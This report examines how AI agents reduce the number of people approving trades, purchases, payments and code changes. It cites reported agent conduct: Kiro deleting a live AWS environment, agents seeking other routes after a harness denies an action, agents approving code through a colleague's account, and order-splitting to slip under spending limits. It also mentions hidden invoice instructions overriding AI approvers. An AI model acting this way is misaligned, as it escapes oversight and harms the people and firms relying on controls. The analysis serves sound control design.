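Owners can also exempt some payments from the signature requirement. Safe, a widely used wallet program on Ethereum, has an optional allowance feature that lets a chosen account spend up to a set amount without the usual signatures. The owners must sign to set it up. If they give the allowance to an agent, no one has to approve its payments up to that amount, even though the wallet still appears as 2-of-3.

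Even when *k* different people sign, they may not judge independently. In February 2025, thieves took about $1.5 billion from Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange, after tampering with the Safe web page its staff used to approve transfers. The signers saw a routine transfer, but the transaction they signed gave the thieves control of the wallet. The signatures were all genuine, but the extra signers added little protection because they relied on the same false display.

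Simpler wallets for agents still require one person's approval. Base, a blockchain network that Coinbase launched, offers a connection that lets an agent prepare payments and currency swaps. According to Base's *Approval Mode*, the user must open a link and approve each transaction by hand, so one person's approval is both required and sufficient. Base says it may add other modes later.

### What US regulators have said about agents

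The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees US brokers under the SEC's supervision, covered AI agents in its annual oversight report for 2026. The report's *GenAI* chapter lists "AI agents acting autonomously without human validation and approval" as the first risk. It also lists the risks that agents may exceed their authority and that firms may struggle to trace a decision made in many steps. The chapter suggests that firms consider where to put a "human in the loop", how to track what agents do and how to restrict them.

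FINRA's existing Rule 3110 requires a firm to have a reasonably designed supervisory system, whatever technology it uses. It doesn't require anyone to approve a trade, and it leaves the number of approvers to the firm. In *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, FINRA executive Ruppert reports that member firms told FINRA staff they were beginning to explore several kinds of agent, including ones that develop strategies and execute trades with "varying levels of human oversight". Ruppert gives no count of firms or approvals, and adds that the observations create no new requirements.

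FINRA's advice is also about agents that firms use in their own business, whereas Robinhood says it does not control, supervise or audit the outside agents its customers connect. An agent that Ana brings herself may therefore get less supervision than one her broker runs, even if both place the same order. In June 2026, House Democrats led by Bill Foster and Brad Sherman wrote to ask the SEC's chair how agentic trading is overseen, with a deadline of 31 July for the reply. Finder, which reports the letter, says the regulatory framework is still being written.

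The table gives the count for a single order or payment and describes the retail services as of autumn 2026. It assumes that Ana instructs the agent.

| Arrangement | Per-action count | Minimum people | Who can change the setting | Who bears the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robinhood, outside agent | 0, unless trade approvals are available and on | 1 | The customer | The customer |
| Robinhood's own agent | 1 by default | 1 | The customer, by turning approvals off | The customer under Robinhood's terms; the law is unclear |
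| Interactive Brokers, AI Instructions tab | 1 | 1 | The client, by authorising autonomous trading if eligible | The client's account |
| Interactive Brokers, autonomous trading | 0 | 1 | The client | The client's account |
| Coinbase, official ChatGPT plugin | 1 | 1 | The customer, by using a custom connection | The customer |
| Coinbase, custom connection | 0 required by Coinbase; the AI application may ask | 1 | The customer and the maker of the AI application | The customer |
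| Schwab pilot | Not settled | 1 | Schwab | The client's account |
| Trading firm's algorithm | 0 for an ordinary order; in the EU, 1 for a release | At least 1; the firm's procedures may require more | The firm, within the SEC's rule or RTS 6 | The firm, when it trades for itself |
| 2-of-3 wallet, three people | 2 | 2 | Any two key holders | The wallet's owners |
| 2-of-3 wallet, Ana's agent holds one key | 1 | 1 | Ana, using her own key and the agent's | The wallet's owners |

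## How many people approve a purchase made by an AI agent?

A person can spend their own money without asking anyone, but spending a company's money requires colleagues to approve, and more of them as the price rises. AI agents now do much of the work between these approvals, such as filling in forms, choosing suppliers and checking invoices. A company can give agents this work and still have the same number of people approve each purchase. But fewer people may approve a purchase if the company lets an AI do it, or if an agent splits the purchase into orders too small to need approval.

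### From request to payment

An ordinary company purchase has six steps:

1. Ana submits a requisition, an internal request that states what she wants and what it costs.
2. Under the company's spending limits, one or more people approve or refuse it.
3. The company sends the supplier a purchase order, which usually commits it to pay if the supplier delivers.
4. A warehouse clerk checks the delivery and records what arrived.
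5. An invoice clerk compares the order, the record of receipt and the supplier's invoice.
6. A payments clerk releases the money.

Accountants call the comparison in step 5 a three-way match. The usual rule, according to Amazon Business, Amazon's service for company buyers, is that the three documents must agree before payment and any mismatch goes to a person.

A company purchase therefore has two points of effect, the order and the payment, and different people may control them. The person who requests a purchase should not approve it, and neither the requester nor the approver should record the delivery or release the payment. Otherwise one employee could invent a supplier and pay it, the fraud that Clark and Wilson described. The three-way match would not expose her, because her order, receipt and invoice would agree. Software can compare these documents as well as a clerk can, but the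 comparison offers little protection unless different people supplied them. The warehouse clerk is harder to replace, because someone has to inspect the delivered goods.

Companies set their own spending limits, often as part of the financial controls that management must assess under Sarbanes-Oxley. Purchasing software doesn't necessarily separate the requester from the approvers. In SAP Ariba, a purchasing system for large companies, a requisition advances only after every required approver has approved it, according to SAP's *Managing Requisitions*. But the requester can be one of those approvers. SAP's *Approve and deny buttons now visible on requisitions* describes a change that makes the buttons easier to find for requesters who are also the first approver. A separate SAP support article explains how to stop people approving their own requests. Unless a company blocks self-approval,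 an Ariba record with two approvals may involve only two people, including the requester.

### A $40,000 order, whole and in pieces

At a fictional company, a manager must approve any order above $10,000, and a finance officer must also approve any order above $25,000. Nobody may approve their own request. Ana wants to buy twenty laptops at $2,000 each. Her $40,000 order needs two approvals, so its per-action count is 2, and it involves at least three people: Ana, the manager and the finance officer. If a different clerk carries out each of the three later steps, the payment takes six people.

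Now suppose an agent drafts the request, picks the supplier and matches the invoice. Placing the order still takes three people, because Ana has to ask for the laptops and two others have to approve them. The payment takes five, since the agent has replaced the invoice clerk. If the company also pays matched invoices automatically, the payment takes four.

The approvers who remain may know less than before. When Ana compared suppliers herself, she could explain her choice to the manager. If the manager and the finance officer both rely on the agent's summary of the quotes, one misleading line can deceive them both. Approvers in Ariba must also accept or refuse a requisition as a whole. If the agent adds a monitor that nobody needs, the manager has to approve it or refuse the laptops too.

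The agent could instead buy the laptops in five orders of four. Each order costs $8,000, so none needs a manager's approval. The per-action count falls from 2 to 0 and the minimum from 3 to 1, even though the total spending and the rules stay the same. Two orders of $20,000 would avoid only the finance officer's approval. With five small orders and automatic payment, only Ana and the warehouse clerk are still involved. If Ana can record deliveries herself, she is the only person involved.

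Employees split orders to avoid spending limits long before AI agents existed. Agents make this easier because they can submit five requests almost as quickly as one, and an agent might split an order without anyone intending to evade the rule. If Ana tells it to get the laptops by Friday, it may place several small orders because those go through at once, while a large one has to wait. There is little public evidence on how often agents do this, but a company can guard against it anyway.

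The obvious remedy is to apply the limits to a running total, such as everything Ana has ordered in thirty days. Her first $8,000 order would still go through. The second would bring the total to $16,000 and require the manager's approval, and the fourth would bring it to $32,000 and require the finance officer's as well. A total for each supplier would be weaker, because the agent could split its orders among five suppliers. A total for each requester would not combine the purchases of five colleagues whose agents each buy four laptops for the same project, so a company might track the project's budget too.

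Software can also help recombine split orders. SAP's *Requisition Assistant* includes an agent that recommends combining requisitions. It could alert somebody to Ana's five requests, but it only makes recommendations, and SAP does not present it as a control on spending limits.

### What agents may do in purchasing software

SAP, Coupa, Oracle and Microsoft all offer agents that prepare parts of a purchase. SAP's agents create requisitions, fill in the forms and suggest other items and suppliers. Coupa's *Request Creation Agent* turns a conversation into a request. Oracle's agent searches for items, fills a cart and submits the requisition. Its chat window has an "Approve" button, which the requester clicks to accept the item or details that the agent proposes, according to Oracle's *AI Agent* guide to creating requisitions. Those clicks don't count as approvals of the purchase, because they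 come from the person requesting it.

Oracle's agents can also take a simple purchase from request to order. Oracle's *AI Agent* guide to autonomous sourcing describes one agent that turns eligible lines of a requisition into a call for bids and invites suppliers, and another that chooses the winner and generates the purchasing documents. The buying company writes a policy that sets the eligible categories, the minimum number of bids and the maximum amount per line.

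The call for bids and the award go to an approver only "when approvals are enabled". Oracle advises companies to make the owner of the negotiation the first approver, so that a human reviews the agents' work. The owner is normally the buyer named on the requisition. With approvals off, nobody has to approve the supplier or the price, though the company may have required someone to approve the requisition earlier.

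The limit per line leaves a gap similar to the one with the five small orders. The agent groups lines from the same requisition into a single call for bids if they fall under the same policy terms. With a maximum of $10,000 per line, five $8,000 lines would all qualify, so the agent could handle the whole $40,000 purchase. A company that wants to cap the total apparently has to set that cap in its approval rules.

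In Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building agents, an AI model can give the approval itself. According to Microsoft's *FAQ for AI Approvals*, the model reads a request and its attachments, applies the company's written criteria and returns "Approved" or "Rejected" with a reason. Microsoft's suggested uses include purchase orders and invoices. Microsoft says a company can make each stage of an approval manual, AI or conditional. If Ana's company gave the manager's stage to the AI and kept the finance officer, her $40,000 order would need one human approval and a minimum of two people. If it gave the AI both stages, the order would need no human approvals and a minimum of one person.

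Microsoft's advice on this is hard to apply. Microsoft suggests using the feature for purchase orders, but warns in the same FAQ that it did not design the feature for decisions about people's health, safety, legal status or finances. Its examples are insurance claims and loan approvals, so it probably means the finances of individuals, but a customer has to guess whether the warning covers a $40,000 order. Microsoft also warns that documents may contain hidden instructions that override the company's criteria. This matters particularly for invoices, because the supplier seeking payment writes the document that the AI approver reads.

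SAP does not list approval among the tasks of its requisition agents. SAP says a person can approve a document from the chat panel of Joule, its AI assistant, but the approval is still the person's. SAP gives its agents more freedom with invoices. It says one of them handles exceptions "autonomously or by guiding users". Exceptions include the mismatches that a three-way match would otherwise send to a person, so an agent that resolves them alone removes a human from the cases that most need judgement. In its product roadmap, *Spend management innovations*, SAP also aims to "eliminate or minimize human intervention" in invoice processing and payment scheduling.

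### Payment batches and supplier emails

Coupa (2026) provides some of the few published figures on purchasing agents at work. It reports that in its first five weeks, the company's payment agent "autonomously ran" 14 batches containing 2,395 payments worth $20.1 million. One customer saved about $2,000 in staff costs in a week and paid roughly $27 in AI fees.

The agent prepares each batch of supplier payments, but a human or "a separate system" must approve the batch's release before money moves, according to *One AI Agent, 2,395 Payments. Still No Final Say*, an article from the payments news site PYMNTS. Coupa's wording alone makes it seem that the agent paid the suppliers. The number of people who approve each action is therefore 1 if a person releases the batch and 0 if another program does. There are no public figures on how often each happens.

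Even when a person releases the money, one approval covers many payments. An average batch held 171 payments worth about $1.4 million. Someone who spent ten seconds on each payment, barely enough to read the supplier's name and the amount, would need almost half an hour. The releaser may reasonably rely on earlier approvals of the invoices, but another Coupa agent automates some of those decisions too. It compares an invoice's attachments with its record, then approves or rejects the invoice.

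Farmlands Cooperative, a rural supplier owned by farmers in New Zealand, uses an agent earlier in the process. Microsoft reports that its Procurement Agent automates half of Farmlands' email about purchase orders and should save the team about 20 hours a week. The agent reads suppliers' messages, summarises the changes they ask for and drafts reminders about late deliveries. Staff decide whether to accept the changes.

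The agent does influence that decision. According to Microsoft's *Procurement Agent overview (production-ready preview)*, it can label a proposed change "Has impact" or "No impact", depending on whether the change would disrupt stock, production or deliveries. The label is meant to let purchasers accept harmless changes quickly, but they are likely to accept a change wrongly labelled "No impact" quickly too. By default the agent does not send emails itself. An administrator can let it send reminders automatically, but Microsoft recommends testing the drafts over a long period first.

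Both sets of figures come from companies that sell the agents. They measure speed and volume but don't show how many mistakes the agents made or how many purchases went through without human approval.

### Whose name is on the approval

Expensify, which handles employees' expenses, has an AI approver called RuleBot. According to Expensify's *Automate Workflows with Agent Rules*, RuleBot joins the company's workspace as a member, and an administrator can select it anywhere they could select a person, including for one stage of a longer approval. Because RuleBot is a separate member, its decisions are easy to tell from a colleague's. However, it also becomes an administrator, and it applies rules that human administrators write. If RuleBot is the only approver, a human administrator could write a rule that applies to their own expenses. The other administrators would see a notice of the new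 rule, but nobody would have to approve it.

Some systems let an agent act with a person's authority instead. In Workday's finance and personnel software, an agent in "delegate mode" works on someone's behalf, and Workday checks that person's permissions. Coupa lets outside agents read and change purchasing data with the permissions of the user who connects them. If a manager can approve requisitions, her agent might be able to approve them too, much as happened at Bashi AI, where agent sessions approved code through a colleague's account. Coupa says this access is auditable but doesn't say whether an approval would be recorded under the agent's name or the manager's.

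Oracle's sourcing agents run through an "integration user", an account that doesn't belong to any person. Someone reading the record can then see that software chose the supplier, but has to look elsewhere to find out who wrote the policy the software followed.

One system can also approve a purchase in another through a connection between them. ServiceNow's *Coupa Spoke* includes an automated action that approves a pending request in Coupa, and SAP's *How to approve/deny/withdraw requisition or invoice using Document Approval API version 2* covers a similar interface for Ariba. An agent with access to either could approve a purchase even if the vendor's own agents never do. The name recorded for the approval presumably depends on which account the connection uses.

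Some vendors let AI agents approve only small staff expenses. Airwallex, a payments company, lets its AI agent approve card expenses and reimbursements but not bills, according to its *Admin guide*. Oracle's *Tutorial* shows customers how to build an agent that approves expenses below $50 and sends larger ones to a manager. This threshold is sensible as long as nobody can split a large expense into small ones.

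### How AP2 records a buyer's consent

When a person shops online, the payment system generally treats a click on "buy" as consent. Kaushik, chief technology officer of the FIDO Alliance, an industry body for online authentication, says today's infrastructure "assumes a human is present at checkout". The Alliance is helping to standardise the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), an open specification for recording what a buyer allowed an agent to do.

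AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* stores consent in signed digital documents called mandates. A checkout mandate shows the shop what the agent may buy, and a payment mandate shows the card network and payment companies what it may pay. A hash, a short code computed from the shop's signed offer, ties each mandate to that offer. If anyone changes the price afterwards, the hashes no longer match and the purchase should fail.

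Suppose Ana wants running shoes. If she is present, the process is as follows:

1. The agent finds a pair for $90, and the shop signs an offer with the final price and contents.
2. The agent passes the offer to a "trusted surface", a screen that must run on ordinary code without a language model, so that the agent cannot reword what she sees.
3. Ana checks the offer and signs both mandates.
4. The shop and the payment companies verify the mandates before they complete the sale.

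Ana sees the final purchase before it happens, so the per-action count is 1. In the other mode, she signs conditions in advance, such as this model in her size for no more than $100. The agent later finds a pair and signs the purchase with its own key, and the shop checks the offer against her conditions, again with ordinary code. The count is then 0, because Ana has given a standing authorisation, though only for a single pair of shoes. The checks would stop a pair that costs $150 but not a badly made pair for $99, unless her conditions excluded it.

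An agent could also try to buy twice on the same permission. AP2 forbids the agent to present the conditions again unless the first attempt has failed, and recommends that the conditions expire as soon as the task allows. But the ban on reuse applies to the shopping agent, which the specification elsewhere treats as a potential attacker, so the ban will work reliably only if the payment companies also watch for reuse.

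AP2 would make it unusually easy to check how many people approved each purchase. The count is one if the buyer signed the final mandates and zero if the agent did. However, a shop may accept a signature because an agent provider it trusts vouches for it, so the evidence is only as reliable as that provider's procedures. AP2 also doesn't specify how long companies must keep the mandates or how they should use them to settle disputes.

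The specification describes the consent of a single user. A company could use AP2 to pay for Ana's laptops, but it would first have to get the manager's and the finance officer's approvals in its own purchasing system. Mastercard and Visa are building similar systems, according to PYMNTS.

### Robinhood's card for agents

Besides the trading accounts for agents covered in the previous section, Robinhood offers a virtual credit card that an agent can use in online shops. The agent shops with its own tools and fetches the virtual card's number at checkout. It cannot see the customer's main card number.

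Robinhood's *Agentic Credit Card* describes two settings. In the first, one person, the customer, approves each purchase in Robinhood's app before it goes through. Customers who choose not to do this must set a monthly limit, and no one then approves individual purchases. With a $500 limit, the agent could make one $500 purchase or fifty $10 purchases without asking.

The Next Web's *Robinhood is letting AI agents trade stocks and spend money on* reports a third option, in which the customer approves only purchases above a certain amount. Robinhood's help page does not list this option, so it may not exist or may have changed since the launch in May 2026. It would suit many people, but it would have the same weakness as the company's $10,000 limit if the threshold applied to each purchase separately.

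Robinhood makes the customer responsible for whatever the agent buys. If a payment looks wrong, its support staff can compare what the customer asked for with what the agent did. This may help settle a dispute, but it happens after the purchase.

The table shows how many people approve a single order or payment as of autumn 2026. The counts apply when Ana instructs the agent and nobody changes the settings during the purchase.

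| Arrangement | Per-action count | Minimum people | Who can change the setting | Name on the approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fictional $40,000 order, with or without an agent to draft it | 2 | 3 | Whoever sets the spending limits | The manager and the finance officer |
| The same laptops in five $8,000 orders | 0 | 1 | Whoever sets the spending limits | None |
| SAP Ariba, agent drafts the requisition | Depends on the company's rules | Depends on the company's rules | The company | The approver, if a person approves |
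| Coupa, release of a payment batch | 1 if a person releases it, 0 if another system does | Depends on the company's rules | The company | Not documented |
| Oracle sourcing agents, negotiation owner approves | At least 1 | 2, if Ana is not the owner | The company's administrators | The negotiation owner |
| Oracle sourcing agents, approvals off | 0 at this stage | 1, unless the requisition needs approval | The company's administrators | None |
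| Microsoft, AI stages only | 0 | 1 | Whoever manages the workflow | Logged as an AI decision; the name on the order is not documented |
| Expensify, RuleBot as the only approver | 0 | 1 | A workspace administrator | RuleBot |
| AP2, buyer present | 1 | 1 | The buyer | The buyer |
| AP2, buyer absent | 0 | 1 | The buyer | The agent, under conditions the buyer signed |
| Robinhood card, approvals on | 1 | 1 | The customer | The customer |
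| Robinhood card, monthly limit only | 0 | 1 | The customer | None |

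## Does agent software remove the second person from two-person controls?

An action that used to require two people can end up requiring only one, even if the company hasn't changed its approval policy. Agents sometimes cause this. But in the best-documented case, an outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing division, the requirement for a second person was probably missing before the agent did anything.

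### Six ways to lose the second person

In the examples below, the written policy either requires Ben to approve what Ana does or splits a task between two people. Most of the changes to these controls are faults in how a company designs or configures them, but a company may also openly decide to accept an automated reviewer or a standing authorisation.

1. The agent inherits its operator's permissions. Ana's account can change the live system directly, but she sends her changes to Ben because the policy requires it. An agent working through her account has the same access and may never send Ben anything, which lowers the per-action count from 1 to 0 and minimum people from 2 to 1.
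2. The software treats the agent's account as a separate party from the person directing it. Ana asks the agent for a change and then approves it herself. The per-action count stays at 1, but minimum people falls from 2 to 1.
3. An automated reviewer fills a slot meant for a person, as Copilot can on GitHub once an administrator allows it. The change still gets its "one approval", but the per-action count goes from 1 to 0 and minimum people from 2 to 1.
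4. A standing authorisation replaces approval of each action. Ben used to approve every restart of a live server, and now he has approved restarts in general. Until he withdraws that permission, the per-action count is 0 instead of 1, and a restart takes one person instead of two.
5. The approval belonged to a form or ticket, and the agent connects directly to the system behind it. Ben's approval unlocked the "order" button on the form, but the ordering system never checked for it. An order through the form has a per-action count of 1 and takes two people, while an order through the direct connection has a count of 0 and takes one.
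6. One person runs agents in several roles. One clerk used to prepare payments and another released them, but now Ana runs an agent for each job. The records still show two accounts, although the per-action count has dropped from 1 to 0 and minimum people from 2 to 1.

Some of these "before" figures are too high by the strict definition. If Ana could always change the live system alone, minimum people was already 1, and Ben was involved only because she followed the policy. The same is true of an ordering system that never checked for Ben's approval. In both cases the agent used an existing route that people had mostly avoided or hadn't known about, so it did not weaken the control.

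A company can close most of these gaps by requiring approval at the step where the action takes effect, which every route has to pass through, and by not counting approval from anyone who instructed the agent. A standing authorisation needs a different remedy because Ben has agreed to step back, so the company has to decide whether its policy allows that.

Agents take part in more than one in five code reviews on GitHub, and Copilot has done more than 60 million, according to GitHub figures cited in Osmani's *Agentic Code Review*. These figures don't show how often an agent has replaced a human reviewer, because Copilot's reviews could not count as approvals until September 2026 and many teams use them alongside a human review.

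### The Kiro outage

In mid-December 2025, AWS Cost Explorer, which shows customers what they spend on AWS, went down for about 13 hours in one of the company's regions in mainland China. An engineer had been using Kiro, a coding agent that Amazon launched in July 2025 and also sells to customers. The outage became widely known when the Financial Times reported it on 19 February 2026.

According to GeekWire, four people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that engineers had let Kiro make changes, and that it had decided the best course was to "delete and recreate the environment", meaning the computing resources on which the service ran. A senior AWS employee called this outage and an earlier one "small but entirely foreseeable".

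In the Financial Times account, as The Decoder reports it, AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the person operating them and gave them the same permissions. The engineers also did not need a second person's approval before making the changes, although AWS would normally require it. Techzine's *AI tools AWS cause hours of disruption to cloud systems* gives the same summary and attributes the point about permissions to Amazon employees.

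Amazon published a rebuttal on 20 February, blaming "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls" and tracing the fault to a misconfigured role. A role in AWS is a named set of permissions that a person or program can take on. Amazon said the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or manual action, and that no customer had contacted it about the interruption.

A spokesperson told The Stack that the engineer's role had "broader permissions than expected". The spokesperson also said that by default Kiro requests authorisation before any action, and that users configure which actions it may take. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* quotes Amazon as calling AI's involvement a "coincidence".

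Kiro's default setting matters less here than Amazon's reply suggests, because the request for authorisation goes to the engineer using the agent. The per-action count was 1 if the engineer approved the deletion, or 0 if the engineer had set Kiro to proceed without asking. The senior employee's remark that engineers let the agent work "without intervention" points towards 0. The minimum number of people was 1 in both cases.

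The two accounts also differ on whether there was a second outage. The Financial Times reported an earlier disruption involving Amazon Q Developer, the company's older coding assistant, but Amazon called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". An AWS spokesperson then told GeekWire that the event had taken place elsewhere in Amazon, so the denial doesn't rule out that an AI tool contributed to it.

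The size of the December outage is also disputed. Amazon said it affected one service in one of 39 regions. Quinn (2026), in *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)*, objects that Cost Explorer went down for an entire partition, a group of regions that AWS keeps separate from the rest. Amazon told TechRadar (*Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*) that the service had failed in one of its two mainland Chinese regions. Either way, the outage was minor and attracted attention mainly because of the agent.

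TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* points out that Amazon has neither confirmed nor denied that Kiro deleted the environment. Both sides have reasons to slant their accounts. Amazon sells Kiro and had set a goal that 80% of its developers use AI coding tools every week, so it has reason to blame a setting rather than the tool. The employees spoke anonymously, and some may have resented that goal. But both sides agree that one engineer had access that let a serious change go ahead without a colleague's approval.

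### Peer review for production access

Amazon named one new safeguard in its rebuttal, "mandatory peer review for production access". Production is the live system that customers use. The Stack noted that Amazon did not say who counts as a peer or whether the rule covers an agent's access.

The word "access" is also ambiguous. If a peer must approve each change to the live system, the per-action count is 1 and the minimum number of people is 2. If a peer only approves the engineer's access for an afternoon, the engineer or an agent can then make any number of changes, and the per-action count is 0. The minimum is still 2 because a peer must grant the access, but this rule would not have required a second person to approve the deletion in December.

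Quinn objects that the review safeguard depends on the kind of staff Amazon had been dismissing. The company cut roughly 14,000 corporate jobs in October 2025 and another 16,000 in January 2026, according to *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026). Many of the people cut in October were middle managers, so not every cut removed a code reviewer, but the cuts do make it harder to add a second person to a large number of changes.

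### The March outages and the 90-day reset

In early March 2026, Amazon's shopping site had four serious incidents within a week. On 2 March, customers saw wrong delivery times at checkout, which led to about 1.6 million errors and 120,000 lost orders. On 5 March, an outage of about six hours kept shoppers from checking out or seeing prices and led to the loss of 6.3 million orders. These figures come from NDTV, citing a Business Insider report about internal Amazon documents.

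Amazon's retail technology group discussed the outages at its weekly meeting on 10 March. Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president in charge, had circulated a document that listed "GenAI-assisted changes" among the factors in a run of incidents since the third quarter of 2025. Someone deleted that reference before the meeting, according to the Financial Times, which saw both versions. Amazon may have been protecting its reputation, or someone may have checked the claim and found it wrong.

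Reports then described two different rules, which are easy to confuse.

The Financial Times reported that junior and mid-level engineers at Amazon would need a senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted changes. The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* adds that Amazon had always had ordinary code review, but that an approval rule specific to AI output would be new. If the senior engineer replaces the usual reviewer, the rule adds no one. The per-action count stays at 1 and minimum people at 2, though the reviewer is better qualified. If the senior engineer approves in addition to the usual reviewer, the numbers rise to 2 and 3.

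Amazon denied that this rule existed, telling Fortune that junior and mid-level engineers did not need senior sign-off (Rogelberg 2026, *'Proceed with caution'*). In a correction on 11 March, Amazon also said it was false that it had "introduced new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools". *Amazon imposes 90 day 'code safety reset' after outages*, in Canadian Occupational Safety, reports a slightly narrower denial, that those engineers do not need senior approval for "every" AI-assisted change. That would leave room for a rule covering some of those changes.

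The second rule is better documented. Treadwell announced a 90-day "code safety reset" for about 335 "Tier-1" systems, the ones whose failure directly affects shoppers. According to NDTV, engineers had to get a change reviewed by two people, record it in an internal documentation and approval tool, and pass an automated check against Amazon's reliability rules. Treadwell called the measures temporary and said their purpose was "controlled friction".

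When a change needs two reviewers besides its author, the per-action count is 2 and minimum people is 3. If ordinary review at Amazon meant one reviewer, the reset added a person. The reports don't specify whether someone can review a change that their own agent made. If Ana can be one of the two reviewers of her agent's change, minimum people is only 2.

The reset and Amazon's denial are consistent because the rule applied to a list of critical systems, whether or not anyone had used AI to write the change. Amazon could therefore truthfully say it had no new approval rule for engineers who use AI, even though many of those engineers suddenly needed two reviewers.

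Amazon's correction also said that only one of the incidents involved an AI tool, and that none involved AI-written code. In that incident, an engineer followed bad advice that the tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. This was probably the outage of 2 March, which the internal documents blamed partly on Amazon Q. If Amazon's description is right, a person stood between the AI's advice and the live system, so the agent had not reduced the number of people involved. The engineer had relied on it too much, and Amazon conceded that its systems let one team's mistake spread further than it should have.

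### After the 90 days

If the reset began with the meeting on 10 March, it ended around 8 June. There is no public record of whether the two-reviewer rule then lapsed, continued or became permanent. Treadwell had promised "more durable solutions, including both deterministic and agentic safeguards", so Amazon planned from the start to hand part of the checking to software. Deterministic safeguards are fixed rules that always give the same answer for the same change. An agentic safeguard would be an AI system that examines changes. If it replaced a human reviewer, the number of human approvals would fall again.

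The company's later statements favor less routine human approval. In June, Eric Brandwine, a vice president at Amazon Security, argued that people who repeatedly approve agents' actions soon do it badly. The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing* reports that he would instead keep a named person responsible for everything an agent does, even when nobody approves the individual steps. Fixed rules prohibit destructive actions, each agent has a ceiling on its permissions, and software narrows those permissions further to suit the task.

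Brandwine also said that every agent at Amazon has its own identity, so logs show the agent acting on behalf of a named employee. This differs from the December account, in which AWS treated the tools as an extension of the operator. It is unclear whether Amazon changed its practice in between or the two statements describe different parts of the company. Separate identities make it easier to find out who set an agent to work. They also make it possible for requesters to approve their own agents' changes, unless the review software uses the "on behalf of" field to exclude them.

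In an October memo, Amazon urged its software engineers to bring AI into their daily work as soon as possible. It also asked teams to judge themselves by long-term results and warned that counts of code changes and reviews are poor targets (Terkowitz, 2026, *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer*). Neither the memo nor Brandwine's remarks settles how many people must now review a change to a Tier-1 system. Brandwine works in security, and the reset was the retail group's.

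### Would the engineer have needed a second person without Kiro?

Kiro opened a way around the two-person control in December if the same engineer, in the same role, would have needed a colleague's approval to type the commands by hand. Otherwise, the control was already missing.

Amazon's account implies that a manual action would not have needed a second person's approval. The company said that a manual action could have caused the same problem, which would be untrue if such actions had needed a second approval. Amazon's remedy was to make peer review mandatory for production access, so it presumably had not required that review everywhere before.

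The word "normally" in the Financial Times account is ambiguous. It may mean that AWS required a second approval for this kind of change but did not apply the requirement when an engineer worked through an AI tool, in which case using the agent removed the second approval. Or it may mean that most engineers needed a second approval but this one did not, because of an overly broad role. The detail about permissions favours the second reading, since a tool with only its operator's permissions cannot do anything the operator could not do directly.

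A third possibility is that the role allowed direct changes, but engineers working by hand still sent theirs through review, out of habit or because their manager insisted. Kiro would then have had the same access without following the same practice, as in the example of Ana's account. The software would have required only one person both before and after the agent was introduced, although two people had usually taken part before.

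To decide among these answers, we would need AWS's records of what the role permitted and how often engineers in that role had changed the service by hand without a second approval in the preceding months. AWS has published neither. The most likely answer on the available evidence is that the engineer could have made the same change alone, and that Kiro used an existing gap in the controls.

TechTarget quoted a similar view from Kyler Middleton, an engineer at the healthcare technology company Veradigm. She said engineers should generally not be able to run commands in production and, "AI or not", should not have so much access without peer review.

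AWS had relied on individual employees long before Kiro. Fortune (2017) describes an outage of S3, the company's widely used storage service, that began when an authorised member of a team investigating a slow billing system ran a command from an established playbook. The playbook was effectively a standing authorisation. That outage lasted more than four hours and affected far more customers than the one in December 2025. In October 2025, a bug in conventional automation software caused a 15-hour AWS outage that disrupted Snapchat, Fortnite and Venmo.

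Amazon's worst outage of March 2026 most clearly supports its claim that such gaps don't depend on agents. According to the internal documents, the outage happened on 5 March after someone was able to deploy a change without going through the formal documentation and approval process. Nobody has said that an agent made the change, and Amazon's statement that only one incident involved AI makes it unlikely. Amazon lost about fifty times as many orders in this outage as in the one on 2 March, which did involve an AI tool.

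### What an agent adds to an existing gap

Kiro may have caused the outage even if it did not remove the second person. An engineer might also have been able to delete a live environment alone, but few engineers asked to fix a small problem in a billing tool would choose to delete everything and start again.

Brandwine says agents tend to do this. An agent asked to upgrade a database can decide to delete and recreate it, even with no attacker involved. If the harness denies permission, the agent looks for another way to get the same result. He reports much better results from telling the agent why the action is off limits, for instance because it would interrupt a live service. His example closely resembles what the Financial Times says Kiro did. It weakens Amazon's argument that any tool would have carried the same risk, because most tools wouldn't choose on their own to delete an environment,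 even though any tool could have used the role's permissions.

According to LeadDev, broad permissions and little oversight can quickly turn a decision about access into a risk to the live system. Frequency also matters. Suppose that one unreviewed change in a thousand causes an outage. An engineer who uses a direct route to the live system twice a month, for emergencies, would cause an outage about once every forty years. If agents use the same route 200 times a month, they would cause one every five months. A company could therefore tolerate this gap in review for decades when only the engineer uses it, but would notice it within a year once agents do.

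Heavy use of AI can also weaken the checks that remain. In *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026), a single anonymous Amazon engineer said colleagues relied on AI so much that "they stop reviewing the code altogether". A survey of 1,100 developers by SonarSource, which sells a code-scanning tool, found that only 48% always check AI-assisted code before committing it. Both sources are about how carefully people review code, not how many people must approve it.

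The main case in Nolan's article involves an agent working without a two-person control. Alexey Grigorev was using Claude Code to update a website when a setup mistake on his new laptop caused the automation to misidentify which resources were live. It erased the site's production system, including a database with years of course material. AWS support helped him restore the data. Grigorev wrote that he had let the agent both make and carry out changes, which removed checks that should have prevented the deletion.

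Grigorev needed nobody else's approval with or without the agent, so the minimum number of people was 1 throughout. He gave up his own check of each step, which lowered the per-action count from 1 to 0. His loss is good evidence that a single person's check can be worth keeping, particularly before a deletion, but it isn't evidence that agents defeat two-person controls.

### Which faults come from agents?

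The clearest evidence of an agent taking a second person's place comes from Bashi AI, the London startup in Manji's study, which is much smaller than Amazon. Agent sessions using the technical lead's account supplied the only valid approval for 71 of its 263 merged changes. The causal test gives a different answer here than in the Kiro case. Without the agent, an engineer's change would have waited until Manji or another colleague approved it, but an agent session could approve it while Manji was doing something else.

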